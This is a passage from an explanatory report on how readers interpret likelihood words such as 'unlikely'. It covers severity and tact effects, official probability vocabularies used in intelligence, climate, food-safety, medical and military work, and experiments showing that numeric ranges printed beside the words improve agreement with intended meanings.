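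Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes the effects of severity and base rate hard to separate. Rarity should lower the number readers assign, so true base rates would predict lower numbers for serious illnesses, the opposite of the result, and may have hidden part of the severity effect. But readers use the base rate they believe in, and someone who has seen many warnings about skin cancer may think it is more common than it is. Weber and Hilton found that severity and perceived base rate both mattered, and that neither explained all of the strong differences between sentences.

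Other researchers have not always found higher numbers for more severe outcomes. Wallsten and Budescu cite a 1991 study by Sutherland and colleagues in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of the risk of death and of illness from a blood transfusion. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, found the opposite, with lower numbers for more severe outcomes. Readers might lower their estimates if they expect officials to exaggerate serious dangers. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, disputed that finding and again found higher numbers for severe outcomes.

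Psychologists also disagree about why severity would raise the number. Weber and Hilton suggested a "worry effect", in which a frightening event draws attention to the higher probabilities that a vague word allows. Another explanation is that readers try to avoid the more harmful error. People may die if a reader underestimates the chance that a dam will fail, whereas the owner may only pay for an unnecessary inspection if the reader overestimates it. A cautious reader who can't tell whether "unlikely" means 10% or 20% therefore has a reason to choose 20%.

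These explanations predict different results when an overestimate would do as much damage as an underestimate. The effect should then disappear if it comes from the consequences of error, however terrible the event, but remain if it comes from worry. An experiment that varies only the severity of the outcome usually also changes how much damage an underestimate would do, so it can't separate the two.

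### Words that soften bad news

People also use likelihood words to be tactful. Someone who says "you might be misinformed" may have no doubt that you are. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), proposed that this explains the severity effect. The worse the news, the more readily listeners assume that the speaker is softening it, so they raise their estimate of the probability to compensate.

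Researchers asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same statement about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, people rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10, matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers averaged the best-fitting values. They then asked people whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact.

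| Condition | Heard uncertainty | Their average | Heard tact | Their average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 83% | 57% | 17% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 40% | 55% | 60% | 74% | 67% |

The eight-point gap between the conditions arose almost entirely because more people heard tact in the sentence about deafness. If only 17% had heard it there, the average for deafness would have been about 0.83 × 55 + 0.17 × 74 = 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. Among the 295 people who heard uncertainty in both sentences, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

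This is good evidence that people who think the doctor is being tactful also give higher numbers, but the order of the questions leaves some doubt about whether seeing tact raised the numbers. People gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's motive, so someone who chose a high number because deafness worried them could have used tact to justify it afterward. The experiment also tested only one word, in a conversation where politeness is natural. Tact is a less plausible explanation for Harris and Corner's results on environmental risks, because a report on flooding isn't written to break bad news to one person.

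Speakers sometimes understate risks out of politeness. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) told 132 Americans that a friend's newly bought used car had a 50% chance of breaking down, or that the friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Participants chose one of seven phrases to tell the friend, then gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were tact or a wish to avoid blame for a wrong prediction. In the car scenario, 51% of the tactful speakers picked a phrase that was too weak, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to convey the probability.

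Readers who always adjust upwards would still often misjudge the risk. About a third of all the choices overstated the 50% risk, and in the investment scenario more of the tactful speakers overstated it than understated it. A few participants said they exaggerated on purpose because it was better to be safe than sorry. The friend hears only the phrase, so they can't tell whether the speaker is being tactful or is alarmed.

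### Words that point towards or away from an event

"There is a small chance the pump will fail" and "the pump is unlikely to fail" can both describe a 10% chance, but the first makes people think about the pump failing and the second about it working. Psychologists call this directionality. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) describes a simple test for it, in which people finish the sentence with a reason. They mention a tennis player's strengths to explain why she has "a chance" of winning, and her opponent's strengths to explain why it is "uncertain" that she will win.

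Directionality can change a decision even when the number stays the same. Teigen and Brun asked people to advise a patient about a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35%. Among people given only a numeric probability, 58% recommended the treatment. If these readers took "quite uncertain" to mean a lower chance than "some possibility", that would explain part of the difference in recommendations, but probably not all of such a large gap.

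A word can therefore act as advice even when the writer meant only to give a forecast. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to judge a financial adviser who had said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. People found the adviser who said "unlikely" more credible when the stock fell, and the one who said 20% more credible when it rose. The format made no difference for "likely" and "about a 70% chance", which both point towards a rise. In a second experiment, the words made the implied recommendation clearer and the numbers made the probability clearer.

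The choice of direction can also show how the estimate has changed. Teigen reports that people tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if it has just risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. A risk matrix can't show this change, because its row names are fixed. Its names also tend to change direction partway down. "Possible" suggests that the event could happen and "unlikely" suggests that it won't, so a small revision that moves a risk from "possible" to "unlikely" can lead readers to stop worrying about it instead of preparing for it.

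### "Unlikely" outcomes that nobody has observed

All the experiments so far concern events that either happen or don't. Many forecasts concern amounts, such as the height of a flood, and people use likelihood words differently for these. In a typical experiment, participants see a chart of how long 100 computer batteries lasted, with most near 2.5 hours and all between 1.5 and 3.5. They then complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the battery will last for ... hours".

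When asked what "unlikely" means, people usually say a chance of 10 to 30%. But *Improbable outcomes* (Teigen, Juanchich and Riege, 2013) found across five studies that when people complete a sentence containing the word, they most often choose a value that never occurred in the data. Given a chart of battery data and the word "possible", people tend to choose the top value, which only 5 to 10% of the batteries reached. If experts expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 cm, people will call a rise of 1 m "improbable".

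An observed frequency of zero doesn't mean a probability of zero. If 3% of all such batteries lasted four hours, a sample of 100 would still contain none that did about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A person who calls four hours "unlikely" may therefore have a few per cent in mind, but this is well below the 10 to 30% that people give when they translate the word into a number. The same people can switch between the two meanings. In one study, participants called a sea-level rise of 45 cm "possible" when a chart showed its frequency as 10%, and later estimated its chance at 50%.

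Low numeracy doesn't explain the results, since people who are good with numbers make the same choices. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) tested whether people mean "at most 3.5 hours" when they write "3.5 hours", which would make their high estimates more reasonable. Only a minority read such predictions as limits, and their estimates were no higher than other people's.

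They also showed that the preference for extremes depends on the word. When people chose both the likelihood word and the amount, only 15% of their sentences named an extreme value, and most named the most common one. People still overestimated how often the most common value would occur. Wording also matters in planning exercises. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" extremes. "Surprising" produced more extreme values, while "probable" and "plausible" produced similar ones.

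An engineer who writes that a two-metre flood is "unlikely" may therefore mean that it is higher than any flood on record. A reader who doesn't know the record may think it has a one-in-five chance. Adding "20%" after the word doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark compared words, numbers and the two combined, and again found a general preference for high values. Teigen reports that the preference for extremes seems to persist even when people are told which numbers the words stand for.

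### Severity counted twice in a risk matrix

A risk matrix treats likelihood and severity as independent. The row is supposed to give a probability p, the column is supposed to give a loss L, and the expected loss is p × L. This works only if the likelihood word means the same probability in every column. If the severity of the outcome changes how people read the word, p depends on the column as well as the row.

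In an invented example, a company's risk register rates both a late delivery and a chemical fire as "unlikely". The delivery would cost $1 million and the fire $10 million. A manager reads "unlikely" as 15% for the delivery and 23% for the fire, an eight-point gap like the one between the numbers for insomnia and deafness.

| Risk | Loss | Manager's reading of "unlikely" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
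| Late delivery | $1 million | 15% | $150,000 |
| Chemical fire | $10 million | 23% | $2.3 million |

If the assessor meant 15% in both cases, the expected loss from the fire is $1.5 million, ten times that of the delivery. The manager thinks it is about fifteen times as large, because the fire's severity also raised the manager's estimate of its probability. As a result, the manager may spend too much on fire protection.

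But the assessor may use words the same way as the manager and have meant 23% for the fire. The manager then understands the word correctly, but if "unlikely" in the matrix is supposed to cover chances under 20%, the fire belongs in the row above, where it might be rated high instead of medium. The register looks the same in both cases, so the manager can't tell whether the company has too much protection against fire or too little.

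The manager also can't correct for severity by subtracting a fixed amount, because disasters tend to be rare, and people often attach a lower number to a word when they think the event is rare. Someone who thinks chemical fires are very rare may read "unlikely" as less than 15%. The weather forecasters gave "chance" a lower number for the deadly vaccine reaction than for the sprained ankle. Tact can also distort the row, for example if an assessor calls a fault in a colleague's design "possible" when she thinks it is probable.

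## Official vocabularies that give words numeric ranges

Organisations issue standard vocabularies so that each likelihood word keeps one meaning, whatever the event and however bad it would be. Since Kent's chart, intelligence services, climate scientists, food safety experts, medicines regulators and military engineers have issued their own. They often chose the same words but gave them very different numbers.

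### Intelligence reports

A 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires US intelligence analysts to take their likelihood words from two rows of synonyms. For example, "very unlikely" in one row has the same numeric range as "highly improbable" in the other. The directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix the rows, and those who do must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Later amendments did not change the ranges.

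The UK's list, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The government had listed no update to it by June 2026. NATO published a shorter list in its 2016 doctrine on intelligence procedures.

| US intelligence | UK Yardstick | NATO (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, almost no chance: 1 to 5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | no term |
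| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5 to 20% | Highly unlikely: 10 to 20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20 to 45% | Unlikely: 25 to 35% | Unlikely: 10 to 40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45 to 55% | Realistic possibility: 40 to just under 50% | Even chance: 40 to 60% |
| Likely, probable: 55 to 80% | Likely, probable: 55 to 75% | Likely: 60 to 90% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80 to 95% | Highly likely: 80 to 90% | Highly likely: over 90% |
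| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95 to 99% | Almost certain: 95 to just under 100% | no term |

The UK's ranges, like Kent's, have gaps between them. Taken literally, the six gaps leave 30 percentage points of the scale without a phrase. They probably do little harm, because the government marks most boundaries as approximate and people tend to round their estimates to a multiple of five. Every multiple of five from 5 to 95% has a phrase except 50%, so a British analyst who thinks an event is exactly as likely as not must choose a phrase for a higher or lower probability or use other wording.

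The US list covers every chance from 1% to 99%, but neighbouring ranges share an end point, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The list has no term for chances below 1%.

The UK government prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. It chose terms and ranges to match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible. It also wants to stop analysts from writing that something "might" happen without committing to a judgment. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should explain any other likelihood wording they use. The UK vocabulary includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase that Kent banned, but gives it a numeric range.

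The UK and NATO define "highly unlikely" with ranges that don't overlap, even though the UK is a NATO member. A British analyst can call a 15% chance "highly unlikely" in a report for ministers, but would have to call it "unlikely" under the NATO list.

### Nested ranges in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, adopted most of the same words and boundaries in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty. It changed where the ranges end:

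| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (EFSA: almost certain) | 99 to 100% | 99 to 100% |
| Extremely likely | 95 to 100% | 95 to 99% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% | 90 to 95% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | 66 to 90% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | 10 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | 5 to 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0 to 5% | 1 to 5% |
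| Exceptionally unlikely (EFSA: almost impossible) | 0 to 1% | 0 to 1% |

The IPCC's ranges are nested, so the wider ones contain the narrower ones. "Likely" covers 66 to 100%, including all of "very likely". This is logical, since an event with a 95% chance has at least a 66% chance. It also suits authors whose evidence shows only that a probability is above two-thirds.

But people normally use the strongest word they can defend. A reader who sees "likely" will tend to assume that the writer rejected "very likely", and so will think of 66 to 90%. Under the IPCC's definition, the writer may have meant 97%. Similarly, "unlikely" can mean a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance. EFSA's separate ranges avoid this problem, but an assessor who knows only that a chance is below 33% has no single word for it.

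Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries of the ranges as "fuzzy". They say that authors with enough information should give the full probability distribution, or a range such as 90 to 95%, instead of a likelihood word. Authors also may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under EFSA's rules, an assessor who can't give any probability reports the result as inconclusive or unknown.

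### Scales for rare side effects and failures

Medicines regulators and engineers often deal with chances far below 1%, and their scales divide that range much more finely. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information sets which word drug companies should use for a side effect's frequency, based on the share of patients who suffer it. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's 2012 safety standard for aircraft, weapons and other systems, has similar levels for accidents. The main text defines the levels mostly in words, and an appendix gives example numbers for the chance of an accident over the life of one item, such as an aircraft.

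| Chance | EU side effects | MIL-STD-882E example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Very common | Frequent |
| 1 to 10% | Common | Probable |
| 0.1 to 1% | Uncommon | Occasional |
| 0.01 to 0.1% | Rare | Remote |
| 0.0001 to 0.01% | Very rare | Remote |
| Under 0.0001% | Very rare | Improbable |

Most steps on these scales divide the chance by ten, which makes the scales roughly logarithmic. They divide small chances more finely than the intelligence scales do, but they group larger chances together, so a "very common" side effect may affect one patient in eight or nearly every patient.

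The military scale also has one very wide level near the bottom, "Remote", which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. An accident that would cost $1 billion has an expected loss of $1 million at the upper end of that range and $1,000 at the lower end, but the risk matrix puts both probabilities in the same row.

Distinguishing between small chances takes a lot of data. If a drug causes liver damage in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) of including no cases. The trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The EU therefore has a "not known" category for side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data.

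### The same word in different fields

Of the four words that assessors commonly use for low chances, only two appear in most of the lists, and no list defines all four:

| Vocabulary | Unlikely | Very or highly unlikely | Remote | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 20 to 45% | 5 to 20% | 1 to 5% | not defined |
| UK Yardstick | 25 to 35% | 10 to 20% | above 0 to 5% | not defined |
| NATO | 10 to 40% | under 10% | not defined | not defined |
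| IPCC | 0 to 33% | 0 to 10% | not defined | not defined |
| EFSA | 10 to 33% | 5 to 10% | not defined | not defined |
| EU side effects | not defined | not defined | not defined | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| MIL-STD-882E example | not defined | not defined | 0.0001 to 0.1% | not defined |

The lists roughly agree on "unlikely" but differ by orders of magnitude on "remote", even within the US government. Intelligence analysts may use "remote" for chances of 1 to 5%, while in the engineers' example it means 0.0001 to 0.1%. The two ranges are a factor of 10 apart at their nearest ends and 50,000 at their farthest. The gap is wider still for "improbable", which means 20 to 45% in an intelligence report and less than one in a million in the military standard.

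Some of this difference comes from what the organisations count. An intelligence analyst usually rates one event, such as a coup, while the engineers rate one aircraft out of many. If each aircraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a certain accident over its life, and the accidents are independent, a fleet of 1,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, of at least one. The military standard allows for this by also describing each level for a whole fleet, where a "remote" accident is one that people can reasonably expect to happen. Someone who copies "remote" into another risk matrix without saying whether it refers to one aircraft or the fleet can therefore change its meaning.

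The EU's official definition of "rare" is far from ordinary usage. If a million people take a drug, a side effect the EU defines as rare will affect between 100 and 1,000 of them. Lay readers in the health surveys put "rare" at roughly 10% on average, which would be 100,000 people and count as "very common" in the EU's terms. Even someone who takes "rare" to mean 1% is ten times above the EU's upper limit.

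### What a symmetric scale hides

The intelligence and climate scales are roughly symmetric around 50%, so they divide small chances no more finely than near-certainties. This is a weakness when officials use them to rate disasters.

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment ranks the most serious dangers to the country. Guidance for an older edition, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), allowed officials to include an event if the evidence suggested it had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The Yardstick's "remote chance" covers both an event at that threshold and one with a 5% chance, which is 5,000 times as likely.

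The public version of this assessment, the National Risk Register, scores likelihood from 1 to 5. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials use the Yardstick to score terrorist and cyber attacks, so that these can go on the same matrix as floods and industrial accidents. In the 2023 register, 1 meant a chance below 0.2%, 2 meant 0.2 to 1%, and 3 meant 1 to 5%. All three fall within the Yardstick's "remote chance", so officials need a percentage as well as the phrase to know which score to give an attack.

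### How the IPCC combines likelihood with confidence

Under the rules that Mastrandrea and colleagues set out, an IPCC author team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. It can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The team adds a likelihood word only if it can also derive a probability from statistics, models or expert judgment. If it knows that rainfall in a region will increase but has little idea by how much, it should give a confidence level and no likelihood word.

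IPCC authors should normally have high or very high confidence before they use a likelihood word, and they then don't have to state the confidence level. A bare "likely" in an IPCC report therefore implies high confidence, but a reader who hasn't seen the rules can't know that. If confidence is lower, the authors have to say so. The reports contain phrases such as "very unlikely (medium confidence)", which would break ODNI's rule for US analysts.

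The UK government also keeps the ratings separate. Its analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. With the rating, they state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability. But in its guidance for the previous assessment, the IPCC had equated high confidence with about an 8 in 10 chance of being right.

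### How IPCC authors use the two scales

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people who had written the later two reports or overseen the use of the scales. Most interviewees distinguished likelihood, which describes the result of a particular model or statistical analysis, from confidence, which is how much the authors trust that result. But one author thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust and differed only in whether the evidence was quantitative.

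The two views can lead to different words for the same finding. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a glacier will disappear by 2100. The authors think there is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and if it isn't, they put the glacier's chance of disappearing at 50%. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. An author with the majority view could write "very likely (medium confidence)", since the model's result is above 90%. An author with the other view would write "likely", which covers 81.5%. A reader who doesn't know which convention the authors followed can't tell whether "likely" describes a model's output or a judgment that already accounts for the chance that the model is unsound.

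Janzwood found that a team working on glacier projections had numbers it could have expressed as likelihoods. The team chose "medium confidence" instead because the models were relatively simple, but one member admitted that the team had not done so consistently.

The authors hardly used the numeric scale in the summaries that governments read. Likelihood words made up only about 5% of the uncertainty terms in the summary of the report on land and about 1% in the one on oceans and ice, while confidence terms made up 94% and 98.5%. The topics explain part of this, because authors who study social effects or land policy often have no model that produces probabilities. In the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, 71% of the likelihood words in the chapters came from one chapter, which had 42% of the report's physical climate scientists. Only two of Janzwood's 14 interviewees had worked on an IPCC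 physical science volume, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood words most.

IPCC authors also found it hard to stop using the words in their everyday sense. The report on land stated that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary", where "likely" apparently did not refer to a probability range. The IPCC prints its defined terms in italics, so a careful reader could notice that this "likely" had its everyday meaning, but other readers would assume it meant at least 66%. Some teams also left the uncertainty terms until the text was almost finished, and several interviewees blamed inconsistent wording on lack of time.

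Low-confidence findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries, because space was short and the authors expected governments to ask why they were being told about weakly supported findings. Leaving these findings out makes sense for most subjects but conflicts with another part of the guidance. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with severe effects, for which evidence is often thin.

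### How experts from different disciplines read them

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who were writing for the IPCC in 2018. Of the physical scientists, 87% said they were familiar with the guidance, compared with 64% of the social scientists and 64% of the engineers. 81% of the physical scientists said they followed it always or very often, compared with roughly half of each of the other two groups. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so two or three different answers would have changed their percentages considerably.

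The researchers then asked what probability range the experts would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely" when each term came with high or medium confidence. They counted a range as accurate only if it fell entirely within the official range.

| Phrase | Official range | Experts' ranges that fell inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66 to 100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66 to 100% | 18% |
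| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0 to 10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0 to 10% | 20% |

These are low figures for people whose job was to apply the scale, but the test was strict. An expert who read "very unlikely" as 2 to 12% failed it, although most of that range is correct. The consistency rate would have been less strict because it uses only the best estimate. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* misprints two of the IPCC's official ranges, but not the ranges for the two terms tested.

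The drop between high and medium confidence is harder to dismiss. When the experts saw "medium confidence", they gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They were treating confidence as information about the probability, which the guidance tells them not to do. The official range for "likely" is the same at every level of confidence. Their response would be sensible for the glacier model, where doubt about the model lowers the overall probability from 95% to 81.5%.

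Among the experts, earth scientists gave accurate ranges more often than social scientists, and people who identified with several disciplines did better than those who named only one. Some social scientists objected to the scale itself, including one who asked how anybody could state the likelihood that mainstream economics is right.

### The Seventh Assessment

The IPCC left the 2010 guidance unchanged for its Sixth Assessment, partly to keep the reports consistent, and appears to be using it again for the Seventh. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops in February 2026, still cites the 2010 note as the source of the confidence scale. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing, and one of the workshops was due to consider how systematic reviews could improve the way authors assess uncertainty, so the guidance could still change.

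Changing the IPCC's scale now would come late for the volume on physical science, because its authors would have to re-rate the findings they have already drafted. Outside experts reviewed the first draft from August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), and the authors met in Tanzania in November to work through the comments (Davies, 2026).

Researchers continue to propose changes. A July 2023 workshop at the University of East Anglia called for uncertainty rules that work across disciplines. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors who assess climate policies base their confidence levels on systematic reviews, so that others can trace and repeat the judgment. Helgeson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that authors' confidence levels should depend on how wide a probability range is. A team could then have low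 confidence that a probability lies between 90 and 95%, but high confidence that it lies between 60 and 100%.

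## Whether printing the numbers beside the words helps readers

An official range can only help readers who see it. The IPCC includes its table of likelihood words and their ranges in every report, but someone who turns straight to a finding about sea levels sees only the word "likely". Since 2009, psychologists have tested whether people understand such findings better when the range appears in the sentence itself, as in "likely (66 to 100%)".

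### Climate findings with and without the range

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes the first of these experiments, which had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. They read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that could have been meant. Some people saw only the words. Others also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it with a click. The rest saw a numeric range next to each word, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one inside it.

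The readings were regressive, meaning closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Ranges in the sentence made them less so:

| Word | IPCC range | Median without a range in the sentence | Median with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The medians without a range combine people who had the table with those who didn't. For this combined group, adding "very" to "unlikely" made no difference. Printing a range in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped only a little. Across the four words, 14% of the ranges people gave fell entirely inside the official one with the table, compared with 6% without it.

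Even with a range in the sentence, the median for "very unlikely" was well above the IPCC's limit of 10%. Convoluted sentences don't seem to explain this. Budescu and colleagues had reworded four sentences to get enough negative examples, and one now said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the two negatives could answer 90% instead of 10%. But two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no second negative, and the study found no systematic differences between sentences with the same likelihood word. When Budescu, Broomell and Por reanalysed the data with Smithson, they found that negative wording in general made people's judgments worse.

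In 2012, the same three researchers published a similar experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans. According to Wintle and colleagues, the share of best estimates inside the official range was 21% for people who saw only the words, 19% for those who had the ranges in a separate table and 30% for those who saw the range in the sentence. The four official ranges cover 10, 33, 34 and 10 points of the scale, so someone who picked numbers at random would land in the correct range about 22% of the time. People weren't answering at random, though, and on average they took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%. Answers near 50% fall outside all four ranges.

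A larger study in 2014 covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the design and the results. Almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see either the sentences with a separate table or the same sentences with the ranges included. These were the consistency rates:

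| Word | Separate table | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Printing the numeric range in the sentence roughly doubled the share of best estimates that fell within the intended range for the two most extreme words. But even with "less than 10%" printed next to "very unlikely", about two-thirds of the best estimates were too high. The pattern was similar in every sample, and the printed ranges also made interpretations more alike across languages.

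People with the separate table could open it through a link. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the larger 2014 study did so only one time in eight. The 27% therefore mostly measures how people read the words when they don't consult the table. This is realistic, since few readers of a climate report probably check a table every time they see "likely".

Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) concluded that the IPCC's language creates public doubt. That goes beyond the experiments, which measured how people read the words, not whether the words changed their views of climate science. Regressive readings can also make climate change seem more dangerous. One sentence in the Illinois study described a large, abrupt change in a major system of ocean currents this century as "very unlikely". Someone who reads this as a 33%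 chance will be more worried than the authors intended.

### A table one click away

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the US intelligence ranges, which, unlike the IPCC's, are not nested. More than half of the 924 participants lived in Australia and only 3% in the United States. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, on subjects such as the outlook for Afghanistan. One group saw only the likelihood words, another could click a link to the official table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

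Wintle and colleagues scored the answers mainly by percentage overlap, which penalises readers whose ranges are narrower than the official ones. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore rescored the same data by how much of the reader's own range lay inside the official one. If the official range for "likely" is 55 to 80%, someone who reads it as 60 to 75% scores 60% on the original measure and 100% on the new one. Mandel and Irwin also dropped answers in which the minimum was higher than the maximum, whereas Wintle and colleagues had put the numbers in order.

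| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Mandel and Irwin's new measure raised every score, but brackets still helped far more than the link or the pop-up. Their measure is generous to people who give a very narrow range, since anyone who names a single number inside the official range scores 100%. The earlier measure penalises precision, so the conclusion is more convincing because both measures support it.

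Many participants never looked at the official ranges. Of those with the link, 47% clicked on it, on average for two of the eight statements. Of those asked about the pop-up, 46% said they had used it. Among people who used these features at least once, overlap on the original measure rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up, compared with 66% for brackets. These figures probably overstate how much the features would help everyone, because people who look things up tend to be more careful anyway.

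### When everyone sees the table first

Readers might do just as well with a separate table if they read it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this by showing all participants NATO's list of likelihood words at the start. They also added a format missing from the earlier experiments, in which the sentence gave the numeric range without a likelihood word.

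The 1,202 participants, all from Canada or the United States, read about 1,000 displaced civilians in a humanitarian crisis. An analyst then judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some people read only the word, some read the word with its range and some read only the range. They could look at the list again before giving their estimates. These are the results for people who had seen the full list:

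| Format of the judgment | Overlap | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 72% | 69% |
| Range only | 75% | 69% |

People who had just read the definitions still did badly when the sentence contained only the word. In that format, the median reading was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 37% of people gave a best estimate within one point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range.

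Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate likelihood words into numbers at all. About 11% of those who saw only the word answered around 50% and gave nearly identical lowest and highest values. But some of them may have been reading inattentively and taken the 50% from the phrase "half of these civilians" in the scenario. That phrase could also mean either exactly half or at least half. The other formats gave readers a second number to use, which would explain why so few of them answered 50%. Testing an event described without a number would help separate these explanations.

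When Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered about 50%, the median readings of both words fell inside NATO's ranges, but people who saw only the word still agreed with NATO's list less than the others did. The answers near 50% therefore don't fully explain that group's low agreement, though they clearly explain why the median for both words was 50%.

About 55% of the people shown the full list looked at it again, and 64% of their best estimates fell inside the official range, compared with 55% for those who didn't look again. People who looked again but whose sentence contained only the word still did worse than people who saw the range in the sentence.

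### How much the printed range helps

Putting the range in the sentence raised the consistency rate in all of these experiments, but by different amounts:

| Experiment | Official list | Separate table | Range in the sentence | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2012 | IPCC | 19% | 30% | 14% |
| 24 countries, 2014 | IPCC | 27% | 40% | 18% |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 64% | 82% | 50% |
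| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | 40% | 69% | 48% |

The last column shows the percentage by which the share of best estimates outside the official range fell. In the 2014 study, for example, printing the range reduced that share from 73% to 60%, a relative drop of 18%. Printing the range cut the share by about half for the intelligence lists but by less than a fifth for the IPCC's.

Some of the difference comes from where the organisations set their boundaries. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% agrees with the US and NATO lists but not with the IPCC's, where "likely" starts at 66%. "Very unlikely" covers 15 percentage points on the US list and 10 on the IPCC's. The participants also differed. Wintle and colleagues recruited people who had asked to hear more about a research project, and these people may have read more carefully than a cross-section of the public.

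### Whether the word interferes with the number

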